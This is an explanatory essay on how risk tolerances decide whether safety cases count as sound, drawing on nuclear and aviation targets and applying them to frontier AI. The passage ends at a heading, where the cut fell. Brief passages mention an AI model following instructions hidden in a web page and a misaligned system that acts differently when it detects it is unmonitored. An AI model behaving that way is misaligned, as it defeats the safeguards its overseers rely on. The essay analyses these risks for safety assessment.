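# Risk tolerance and the soundness of AI safety arguments

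## What a safety argument claims and what decides whether it counts as sound

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer normally writes one before a major decision, such as whether to start up a reactor or release an AI model. An independent reviewer then examines it, and a board or regulator decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives (what would count as safe enough), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and scope (the conditions of use under which the safety case holds). The developer has the burden of proof, and reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

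Most of the difficulty in claiming that a system is safe enough lies in deciding what counts as "enough". Engineers can learn a good deal from tests about how a system behaves, but not how large a chance of disaster people ought to accept, how sure anyone should be that the chance is that small, or whether the answer should be a plain yes or no. Somebody has to choose these standards, and the same argument with the same evidence can pass under one choice and fail under another.

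### Where safety cases come from

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other heavy industries long relied on following design rules to assure safety. Buhl and colleagues recount that a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that approach, because a company could follow the rules without ever assessing the safety of its system as a whole.

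The best-known of these accidents is the fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people in July 1988. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for every installation. Regulations followed in 1992, and from the end of November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation on the UK continental shelf unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, had accepted its safety case. The regulations required operators to reduce the risk from major accidents to the lowest level "reasonably practicable", a standard that isn't expressed as a number. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found evidence of a substantial fall in risk,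 but attributed part of it to the industry's own reforms after the disaster.

A company can also finish a safety case and have it signed off when its conclusion is wrong. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a bay with no fire suppression. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, wrote that the manufacturer had spent four years on a safety case that declared the aircraft safe but left 40% of the identified risks open or badly handled, including the fatal one. He wanted to rename such documents "risk cases" so that their writers would stop assuming the conclusion. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. There is little hard evidence in general that safety cases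 work, though most practitioners believe they do.

Since 2024, researchers and governments have applied the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models, started a research programme on safety cases that year. It reasoned that the models of 2024 were too weak to cause the worst harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so a developer could argue that a model was safe by testing its capabilities. That argument would no longer work for much stronger models, and developers would need others. A regulator would also struggle to write one lasting list of rules, because companies approach safety differently and the technology changes fast. With a safety case, the developer chooses the method and has to justify the result.

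Feakins and colleagues think that much was lost when writers on frontier AI borrowed the safety case from older industries. In aerospace, engineers develop a safety case alongside the design from the first drawings, and an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions they made throughout. Writers on frontier AI mostly take a finished model and ask whether anyone can find a reason not to release it. If that criticism is fair, the record of safety cases in older industries supports the AI version less than the shared name suggests.

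### A small example

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks. The case's top-level claim, or overall conclusion, is that deploying a certain AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The two sub-claims supporting it are that the system would not help attackers with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

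One branch of the argument for the second claim is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on three smaller claims, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown. It also depends on a fourth claim, which is easy to forget, that the three activities follow one another without delay. Staff tested the shutdown procedure and it worked, which is evidence for the shutdown claim.

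Now suppose someone finds evidence that suggests staff will not follow the procedure under pressure. This is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. It casts doubt on the assumption that the test resembled a real emergency. Barrett and colleagues distinguish defeaters by what they attack. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a past incident in which the shutdown took two weeks. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as missing pages in a test log. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence itself is good. For example, the team may have run its test on a much smaller system. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposed template for recording such doubts, includes this kind of mismatch between evidence and claim among its examples.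 The developer can refute a defeater, change the system so that the defeater no longer applies, or knowingly accept it and keep it on file as a residual doubt.

In another branch of the same example, the developer claims that no novel attack has so far cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection, and infers that an AI-enabled attack would not do so either. The claim near the top of the tree is "no risk of novel cyberattacks", but this sub-claim allows up to a billion dollars of damage before the shutdown. It therefore introduces a risk tolerance without any argument that a billion dollars is the right figure. Barrett and colleagues, who do not offer the fragment as a strong argument, note that a reviewer could also object that it considers only monetary harm.

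### Valid, sound, and sound enough

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are actually true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but it is not sound because the premises are false. A sound argument, in this sense, always has a true conclusion.

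The concept of validity applies quite well to safety cases. In the cyber example, the three claims about monitoring, revision and shutdown guarantee the seven-day conclusion only with a fourth claim, that there are no delays between the steps (given the time each step takes). Soundness is harder to apply, because nobody can know for certain that a test was representative or that a list of hazards is complete.

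Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, keep the logician's terms "valid" and "sound" but loosen the second. In logic, a sound argument needs true premises. Because fallible people cannot establish that premises are true, Bloomfield and Rushby accept premises that are "reasonable or plausible", which makes the conclusion no more than reasonable or plausible either. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, describes how this works. An assessor weighs the evidence for each claim at the bottom of the argument tree and, once the claim's credibility crosses some threshold, accepts it as a premise and reasons as if it were true. Barrett and colleagues use a version in which a safety case is sound if every deductive step is valid and every inductive step (one that makes its conclusion probable rather than certain) crosses a threshold fixed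 in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby want all reasoning between claims to be deductive, which is a stricter requirement. They argue that a step which merely "strongly suggests" its conclusion either is a fallacy or lacks a sub-claim, either of which can leave a safety flaw unnoticed.

On either version, a safety argument can be sound even if its conclusion is false, which is impossible for a sound argument in logic. Its soundness also depends partly on a threshold that a person picked. If someone lowers the threshold from 99% to 90%, an unsound argument may become sound even though the system and the evidence have not changed.

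Bloomfield and Rushby add a safeguard they call indefeasibility. The assessors must have searched for doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. Known doubts may stay in the file, but the assessors must rule out having overlooked one that matters. The Nimrod case would have failed this requirement by a wide margin. But the judgment still depends on how much risk people accept, because that determines which doubts could change the decision. Suppose that a doubt, if left unresolved, adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. That is negligible if people accept a one-in-a-thousand chance, but it is enough to reject the case if they accept only one in ten million.

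### The risk in a claim and the confidence in it

Two probabilities are easily confused here. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow. She has been wrong about one in twenty such forecasts, so she might add that she is 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes how reliable her forecasting is, rather than the weather she predicts.

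The parallel with safety is closer if the forecast is a probability. Suppose the forecaster says that the chance of rain in a certain valley tomorrow is 10%. Rain would not show she was wrong, since things with a 10% chance happen all the time. But the 10% could be wrong. Her computer model works well on the coast, say, and she is only 95% sure that it suits the valley. The 10% is the risk she claims, and the 95% is her confidence in that claim. Ten more years of rainfall records from the valley might raise her confidence to 99% without changing the 10%.

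Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, use a coin to explain the standard names for the two sources of doubt. The number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is uncertain because the tosses are random (aleatory uncertainty). If nobody knows whether the coin is fair, that ignorance adds further uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty), which inspecting the coin can reduce.

The forecaster can combine the two numbers. If she thinks the chance of rain is 60% when her model does not suit the valley, her overall probability of rain is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 12.5%. That figure is enough for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, but a regulator has reason to want the numbers behind it. A well-understood 12.5% calls for a different response than a 12.5% from a probably good model with a small chance of being badly wrong, because further study would probably change only the latter.

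Developers can also trade the strength of a claim for confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues contrast the very strong claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the weaker claim that the probability of damage above some amount is no more than some percentage. Few reviewers would have much confidence in the first, but they might have much more in the second. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from conventional engineering, where standards grade systems by safety integrity level, from 1 (low) to 4 (high). An assessor who is 90% confident that a system reaches level 3 might, with some extra modelling, become 99% confident that it is better than level 2. Neither statement is safer in any absolute sense, and an assessor can't decide which to accept using a standard that specifies only the level or only the confidence required.

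The sample safety case in Buhl and colleagues sets a limit on risk but no minimum for how confident the developer must be that the system stays below it. Risk counts as unacceptable once the probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million a year. The developer only has to explain how confident it is that the system stays under that limit.

### The highest level that a sound argument covers

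Developers face the question of safety again with every stronger model. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) deliberately simplifies the problem by placing AI capability on a single scale. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its *safety range* extends up to the most powerful system it can build or deploy safely. The main task is to keep the frontier inside the range, and three factors help: safety progress, which widens the range; risk evaluation, which tracks where the frontier and the range are; and capability restraint, which holds the frontier back when it would otherwise overshoot. His later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, keeps the same three factors. He wrote it while working at Anthropic, but in his own name.

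In a footnote, Carlsmith concedes that "Deploying safely isn't a binary", and adds that the model works for any fixed standard, such as a given probability of failure. The reasoning about frontiers and ranges does hold for each standard, but the safety range differs from one standard to the next. Anyone who wants to know where the range ends, or how far it moved last year, therefore has to fix the standard first. Another footnote lists differing probabilities of risk and differing severities of misbehaviour among the things the model leaves out.

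The safety range depends on what a developer can do, whether or not anyone can demonstrate it. The *covered level* is the highest capability level for which someone has a sound safety argument. Either can exceed the other. A developer may be able to run a system safely without being able to show that it is safe, and an argument that is sound only in the looser sense may cover a dangerous system.

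The covered level is an attractive measure of progress in alignment because it puts different kinds of work on one scale. Nobody knows how to add a better method for reading a model's internals to a better scheme for monitoring its actions, but both matter to the extent that they let someone argue for the safety of a more capable system than before. The measure also bears directly on decisions, since a frontier above the covered level means that a developer has built a system for which no adequate safety argument exists. AISI in effect gave a rough estimate of the covered level in 2024, when it wrote that capability tests sufficed for existing models and that full safety cases for significantly more advanced ones were not yet possible. The measure has weaknesses, however, because capability has more than one dimension, as Carlsmith acknowledges, and the covered level can rise because assessors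 have become more credulous.

The literature has no agreed notation for any of this, so the following is homemade. Let *k* be a capability level and let *R*ₖ be the risk at that level, meaning the probability of a stated harm, over a stated period and scope, if the developer deploys a system of level *k* with its safeguards in place. Let *T* be the risk tolerance and *c* the confidence demanded. Level *k* is covered if the assessor's probability that the risk at *k* is at most *T* is at least *c*:

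$$P(R_k \le T) \ge c$$

The covered level is the highest *k* that meets this condition:

$$K(T, c) = \max\{\,k : P(R_k \le T) \ge c\,\}$$

*T* is inside the brackets and *c* is outside, which is the same as the forecaster's distinction. *K* is undefined unless both have values. Suppose an assessor is 97% sure that the risk is within tolerance at level 3, and 80% sure at level 4. The assessor will report a covered level of 3 if *c* is 95%, and 4 if *c* is 75%.

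The last setting is the form of the verdict. The condition above gives a yes or no for each level. An assessor could instead report the probability for each level, such as 97% for one and 80% for another, and let the decision-maker choose the cutoff *c*. This graded report keeps more of what the assessor knows, but it has no single covered level until someone chooses *c*. It still needs a *T*. Feakins and colleagues describe choosing *T* as a decision for regulators, users and developers about how much remaining risk they are willing to accept, so it is not a technical choice.

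## Numerical risk targets in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation chose values of *T* decades ago and explained in writing how they chose them. They mostly started with a risk that people already lived with and took a fraction of it. They used judgment to set the size of the fraction and to take some of the steps from there to the figures engineers use today.

### The American safety goals for reactors

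Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, traces the American goals to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Recommendations from the presidential commission on the accident led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the national regulator, to work out how safe a reactor should be. The NRC published a first version of its goals in 1983, evaluated it for two years and issued the final policy in 1986.

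The NRC set two numerical objectives. For an average person near a plant (within one mile, as the NRC calculates it), the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people in the wider area (within ten miles), the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

The NRC put accidental deaths of all kinds at roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first limit, 0.1% of that, is 5 in 10 million a year. Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the second limit is 2 in a million. The choice of 0.1% can't be derived from the mortality statistics. Many industry commenters wanted 1%, which would have made both limits ten times looser.

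An operator can't easily check a plant against either objective, because the risk depends on the wind, the evacuation and the dose each neighbour receives. The NRC therefore uses two substitute measures that engineers can calculate from a model of the plant. Core damage, in which the fuel overheats badly enough to break down, should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before the neighbours can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 years.

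Some illustrative figures show how the stand-ins connect to the objectives. Suppose a large early release would give the average person within a mile a 3% chance of prompt death. Suppose also that core damage would give the average person within ten miles a 0.4% chance of fatal cancer, even if the containment building failed every time. The yearly risks at the two limits are then

$$10^{-5} \times 0.03 = 3 \times 10^{-7} \quad \text{(prompt death; limit } 5 \times 10^{-7}\text{)}$$

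$$10^{-4} \times 0.004 = 4 \times 10^{-7} \quad \text{(cancer; limit } 2 \times 10^{-6}\text{)}$$

A plant that meets the stand-ins would meet both objectives, with a wider margin on the cancer objective. The 1986 policy, which was never a regulation, mainly influenced later guidance, including the guidelines NRC staff use to decide whether an older plant must add new safety equipment.

The policy also accounts for uncertainty by having the NRC compare its goals with the mean of the possible frequencies in a reactor risk model, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose analysts give 90% probability to a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year and 10% to a frequency of 1 in 1,000, because they may have misjudged the local earthquakes. The most likely value is one-tenth of the limit of 1 in 10,000, but the mean is 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³, or about 1.1 in 10,000, so the uncertainty about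 earthquakes makes the plant narrowly fail.

Requiring the mean to be below the limit is still different from requiring confidence, written earlier as P(*R* ≤ *T*) ≥ *c*. Suppose the analysts give a second plant a 60% probability of a frequency of 1 in 100,000 and a 40% probability of 2 in 10,000. Its mean is 0.86 in 10,000, so it passes, even though the analysts see a 40% chance that its true frequency is double the limit. A regulator who demanded 90% confidence would have made the opposite choice in both cases, accepting the first plant and rejecting the second. The results differ because the mean depends on how high the frequency could be, whereas the confidence requirement depends only on how likely the frequency is to exceed the limit.

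### Tolerable risk in Britain

British regulators judge risk against two boundaries from the Tolerability of Risk framework, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) developed for nuclear power stations and extended to other industries in 2001. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable" for both. Between the boundaries, a risk is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Operators have a legal duty to do this at every level of risk.

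HSE based the boundaries on the risks that people in industry faced. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 was about the highest that any large group of workers faced, in trades such as mining. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower because neighbours have the risk imposed on them and are not paid for it.

The ALARP duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. An operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, a test that goes back to a 1949 court judgment about a coal mine. Suppose a new filter would halve a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that does £10 billion of harm, at a plant with 40 years left to run. The expected benefit is 0.000005 × 40 × £10 billion, or £2 million. The operator must fit the filter at any price up to £20 million if "gross" means ten times the benefit, but only up to £6 million if it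 means three times. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites, accepts such calculations as part of an ALARP argument but not as the whole of it.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014 edition) turns the boundaries into a "basic safety level" and a much stricter "basic safety objective" for each kind of harm. Once a plant meets the objective, inspectors can stop asking for improvements, but the operator must by law go further if a better standard is reasonably practicable. The operator may also be justified in stopping short of the objective if the remaining measures would cost far too much. Two plants with the same calculated risk can therefore get different verdicts if only one still has a cheap improvement available.

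The duty has defenders, but people in the industry have complained that nobody can say when a risk is low enough. In 2026 the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* encouraged a more proportionate approach in the hope of cutting costs and delays. ONR has also been revising its own principles. Its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) opened a consultation that ran from July to September, with the final text due in December. The consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), renames "numerical targets" as "risk indicators" and the basic safety objective as a "regulatory focus level". The latter name is meant to make clear that the lower figure guides how inspectors use their time and isn't a goal for operators.

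#### Accidents with many deaths

A limit on each person's risk treats a plant that occasionally kills one neighbour much like a plant that very rarely kills a thousand. ONR has a separate target for accidents that kill many people. The 1990 report of the public inquiry into a proposed reactor, Hinkley Point C, led HSE to suggest that an accident causing one hundred to several hundred deaths should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and ONR derived its target from that suggestion. In the 2026 draft, the total risk of accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people should stay below 1 in 100,000 a year, and inspectors do not pursue further reductions below 1 in 10 million. The death count includes later deaths from cancer.

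For smaller accidents, ONR sets frequency targets according to the radiation dose someone off the site would receive. Accidents that would give a dose of 0.1 to 1 millisievert, less than a person receives from natural sources in a year, can have a total frequency of up to one a year. The tolerated frequency falls by a factor of ten for each tenfold increase in dose, down to 1 in 10,000 a year for doses above 1,000 millisieverts, which can kill. The lower boundary is a hundred times stricter in every dose band.

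ONR handles uncertainty differently for different purposes. Inspectors compare best estimates with the boundaries, because the boundaries came from real accident rates and a deliberately pessimistic estimate would not be comparable. Where a plant only just meets a target, ONR tells inspectors to take a pessimistic view and avoid arguments about refining the data, since moving an estimate slightly across a line "does not make an unsafe situation safe". When engineers test whether the safety equipment can cope with a given fault, they have to assume the worst, including that a hypothetical neighbour is at the point of greatest dose in the worst weather, and that nobody will help unless the operator can show that help is highly likely.

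The 2026 draft requires the operator to show that the most serious releases are physically impossible, or extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". ONR does not put a percentage on that confidence, but looks for evidence of several independent barriers as well as a very low calculated frequency.

The draft also prevents operators from making a dangerous week of repairs look acceptable by averaging its risk over a quiet year. ONR wants such periods justified separately and does not accept their short duration as the only argument.

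### One in a billion per flight hour

The best-known number in aviation safety began with Concorde. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the history in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on showing that an airliner's systems are safe enough. In the 1960s, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems, such as the controls or the electrics, caused 10% of them. They reasoned that a new aircraft should do no worse, so all its system faults together should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

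That total was hard to use, because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it until they had analysed every system on board and added up the results. The officials got round the problem by assuming that an aircraft has at most a hundred "catastrophic failure conditions", meaning failures that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. They then gave each an equal share:

$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 = 10^{-7}, \qquad \frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

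Each condition may therefore occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the same derivation in the guidance that accompanies *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, and says that the figure of one hundred conditions was chosen "arbitrarily". An aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet the limit for each one and still have three times the intended total risk.

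Less serious failures may happen more often. The FAA's scale runs as follows, with "on the order of" before every figure:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
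| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The FAA describes a catastrophic condition in words as one that is not expected to happen during the whole life of all aircraft of a type. This matches the numerical limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each condition considered separately. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours will fly 60 million hours in total, so a failure at that limit has about a 6% chance of occurring. But a hundred different failure conditions, each at the limit, would cause about six accidents on average.

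To be certified, an aircraft needs more than a calculated one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure. No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable, except in a few cases that any experienced engineer would dismiss as impossible. This rule protects against errors in the calculation, because if the estimated failure rate of one part is wrong by a factor of a thousand, a second, independent part can still prevent a crash. The FAA also does not accept a low calculated probability on its own if experience shows that the failure can happen.

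The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures are rarely precise enough for accurate probabilities. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, it accepts a calculated probability up to about three times the limit as being "on the order of" that limit, but it wants manufacturers to allow for uncertainty conservatively in the calculation. If a manufacturer can't validate a critical assumption, it has to add a margin to the design or the analysis, or show that the conclusion would hold anyway. For a new kind of system, the manufacturer can start with extra precautions, such as frequent inspections, and relax them after collecting data in service.

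The FAA has kept the Concorde figures ever since because it considers the safety achieved with them and the accompanying rules acceptable. It says they are not goals for the accident rate. Flying has become several times safer since the 1960s, so repeating the derivation today would give a stricter limit.

### Why software has levels instead of a probability

Engineers can measure how often a type of pump fails, because pumps wear out and there are many of them. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake is present from the first flight and causes the same failure whenever its trigger conditions occur. A backup computer running the same program will fail in the same way at the same moment, so duplication achieves little for software, although it works well for pumps.

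Very small failure rates are generally hard to demonstrate by testing. Engineers could find every mistake in a simple system by testing it in every state, but the FAA notes that they either cannot list all the states of a complex system or would take too long to test them. Regulators therefore ask for "development assurance", a planned process for catching mistakes in requirements, design and code. The process is stricter for systems that could do more harm.

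The usual standard for aircraft software, DO-178, has five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level E is for software with no effect on safety. In the current version, developers have to meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. At Level C, their tests must run every statement in the program. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program lowers the landing gear when the aircraft is both slow and low, the testers have to vary the speed and the height separately.

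Airbus objected when EASA proposed to treat these levels as safety objectives. EASA replied that, for mistakes in development, "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as Level A. So for software, the regulator replaces the risk figure with a required level of confidence. This fits what engineers can measure, but nobody has shown that software developed to Level A fails less than once in a billion hours, and DO-178 does not assign a failure rate to any level. The case for the levels rests mostly on the good safety record of airliners that use such software.

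### How the predictions compare with the record

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. If each had exactly met the American target of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number of such accidents would be two. Leaving aside partial meltdowns in some early and experimental reactors, there have been three, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The chance of three or more would be about 32% if reactors exactly met the target, so the count is no evidence that they miss it.

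The comparison looks worse if one counts reactors, which is how the limit is defined. Three cores melted at Fukushima, making five in all, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. The chance of five or more would be only about 5% if the meltdowns were independent, but one tsunami knocked out the power at all three Fukushima reactors. A risk model that treats each reactor separately misses this sort of accident.

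The American record alone provides very little evidence about whether reactors meet the limit. One accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years is twice the rate the limit allows, but a fleet that exactly met the limit would have a 39% chance of at least one accident in that time.

Analysts often calculate much lower frequencies for particular plants, on the order of 2 in 100,000 a year. If every reactor in the world had been that safe, the chance of three or more accidents would have been under 1%. The difference is partly because the calculations describe modern or improved plants, while the record includes old ones. Chernobyl's reactor had a Soviet design that Western regulators would not have licensed. The calculations also leave things out. For example, Fukushima's owner had prepared for a much smaller tsunami than the one that came.

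An older report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry, gives other reasons for doubt. The Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee have the same design and owner, yet Watts Bar's calculated accident risk was at first about 13 times higher than Sequoyah's, and still twice as high after some recalculation. A difference of that size between near-identical plants probably reflects the analysts' methods more than the plants. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors had been much less reliable in practice than estimated.

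#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The program took its reading from one sensor at a time.

Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, so it classed the failure in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The tolerated probability was therefore 1 in 100,000 per flight hour instead of 1 in a billion, and the ban on single points of failure did not apply. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose movement in a simulator, but without the other warnings that a bad sensor sets off at the same time, which the crews who died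 also faced.

The mistake lay in an assumption about how the crew would respond, not in the probability that the sensor would fail. The FAA considers it infeasible to put numbers on crew error, so the method doesn't treat it as a probability. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analyst may assume that the crew does the right thing, and the calculation then treats this as certain. In response to the crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that required clearer documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. The FAA's 2024 guidance incorporates these requirements but still doesn't put a number on crew error.

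### What carries over to AI

Starting from an existing risk is the easiest method to apply to AI, and several AI proposals have borrowed figures from these industries. A regulator could take the current yearly risk of a major cyberattack, for example, and decide how much AI may add to it. Aviation's practice of dividing a total risk into shares is just as useful. Suppose a country will accept a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of some disaster from AI. If ten developers each have five systems that could cause it, the equal share for each system is 1 in 50 million. A developer that judged one system against the full 1-in-a-million limit would allow that system fifty times its share.

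Severity tiers also make sense for AI, since a rude chatbot is more tolerable than one that helps make a pathogen. But the 737 MAX shows that a tier is only as good as the estimate of consequences behind it. That estimate is harder to make for a general-purpose model, because the effects of a flaw depend on where people use the model. A tendency to follow instructions hidden in a web page, for example, might spoil a holiday booking or open a power company's network.

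AI safety most obviously lacks failure data. Reactor analysts calculate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of valves and generators recorded at thousands of plants. Nobody has comparable data for the steps by which an AI system might cause a catastrophe. Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run identical copies of a model millions of times at little cost, and so learn a lot about its common failures before release. This helps less with rare failures and with failures that depend on circumstances the testers did not think of.

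Aircraft and reactors also stay much the same for decades. The FAA lets a manufacturer rely on an earlier design's record only if the new design is closely similar, and even a simple modification requires checking whether the old safety assessment still holds. AI developers replace their leading models within months. Aviation treats new systems with extra caution at first and relaxes it as data come in. That approach might suit AI better than the one-in-a-billion figure, but developers would have to keep a model in limited use long enough to collect useful data. Development assurance is also hard to apply to AI. Aviation programmers can check each line of code against a written requirement, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data and has no such lines to check. A regulator could still require more rigorous testing and monitoring where more is at stake, which would keep the principle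 of DO-178 though not its objectives.

The harm from one aviation accident is limited because a crash kills only the people on board and perhaps some on the ground. A reactor accident can do far more damage, but the amount of radioactive material on the site limits it. Some AI harms are limited too, such as a fraud against one bank, and the arithmetic used in nuclear power and aviation suits them well enough. It works badly for harms that could reach everyone. The NRC's limit on prompt deaths among a plant's neighbours, 5 in 10 million a year for each person, would allow 4,000 expected deaths a year if it were applied to the world's eight billion people. It would also allow a 1-in-2-million yearly chance of killing all of them at once. A possible remedy is to build on ONR's separate figure for accidents with 100 or more deaths by adding limits for a thousand deaths, a million and so on, though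 no regulator in either industry has had to decide how small the last one should be.

Another difference is that these calculations are about accidents. EASA's definition of the outside events that an aircraft must withstand includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but not sabotage. In British nuclear power, inspectors judge protection against attackers under a separate set of security principles. Two safeguards that each fail one time in a thousand will fail together one time in a million if the failures are independent. That calculation is invalid if an attacker can disable both safeguards or wait until the first is down. It might also be invalid for a misaligned AI system, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, if the system could tell when nobody was monitoring it.

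## Numerical risk tolerances proposed for AI

AI has no agreed risk limit comparable to aviation's one in a billion. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would treat a severe risk as intolerable. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), such thresholds are still largely qualitative or based on what a model can do, so they don't specify how likely a disaster is allowed to be. Individual researchers and institutes have proposed figures ranging from about one in a trillion a year to 97%. The gap comes partly from disagreement about how much risk is worth taking and partly from the use of different units.

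### What a tolerance has to specify

A 1% limit on risk means little unless the harm is specified. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that people who quote a probability of "doom" from AI may mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that laws in California and New York set a much lower threshold for a catastrophe, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion of damage. These laws define how large the harm must be but not how probable it may be, and a risk tolerance needs both.

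Risk assessors often calculate risk by multiplying probability by severity, but this method fails for the very largest harms. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of extinction would appear infinite, so even a negligible chance of it gives an infinite risk. A usable tolerance for extinction therefore has to limit the probability itself.

The period a risk tolerance covers matters as much as the harm. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 adds up to almost 5% over 50 years. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that 12 months would suit the way companies plan, but notes that a terrorist group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so the harm would fall outside the period.

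The third item is scope. A limit may cover one model, one company or the whole industry, and the narrower the scope, the stricter the limit has to be. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, which used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The industry later switched to a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. Someone also has to decide which harms count as caused by the AI. A limit might include attacks that criminals carry out with a model's help but leave out harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

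Suppose that a society accepts a 1% chance that the AI industry will ever cause some stated catastrophe, and that the industry consists of five companies that will each build ten systems. With equal shares, the limit for each system is

$$\frac{0.01}{5 \times 10} = 0.0002$$

or 1 in 5,000 over the system's lifetime. If each system stays in service for two years, that comes to 1 in 10,000 a year. If every developer instead applied the 1% to each of its own systems, and the systems failed independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

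The division is slightly too strict if several systems share a flaw, because their failures then overlap and the total risk is less than the sum of the individual risks. If more companies enter the market, the division becomes too lenient. A sixth company with ten systems at the same limit would bring the total to 1.2%, so whoever divides the budget has to guess how many systems there will be.

### Absolute and marginal risk

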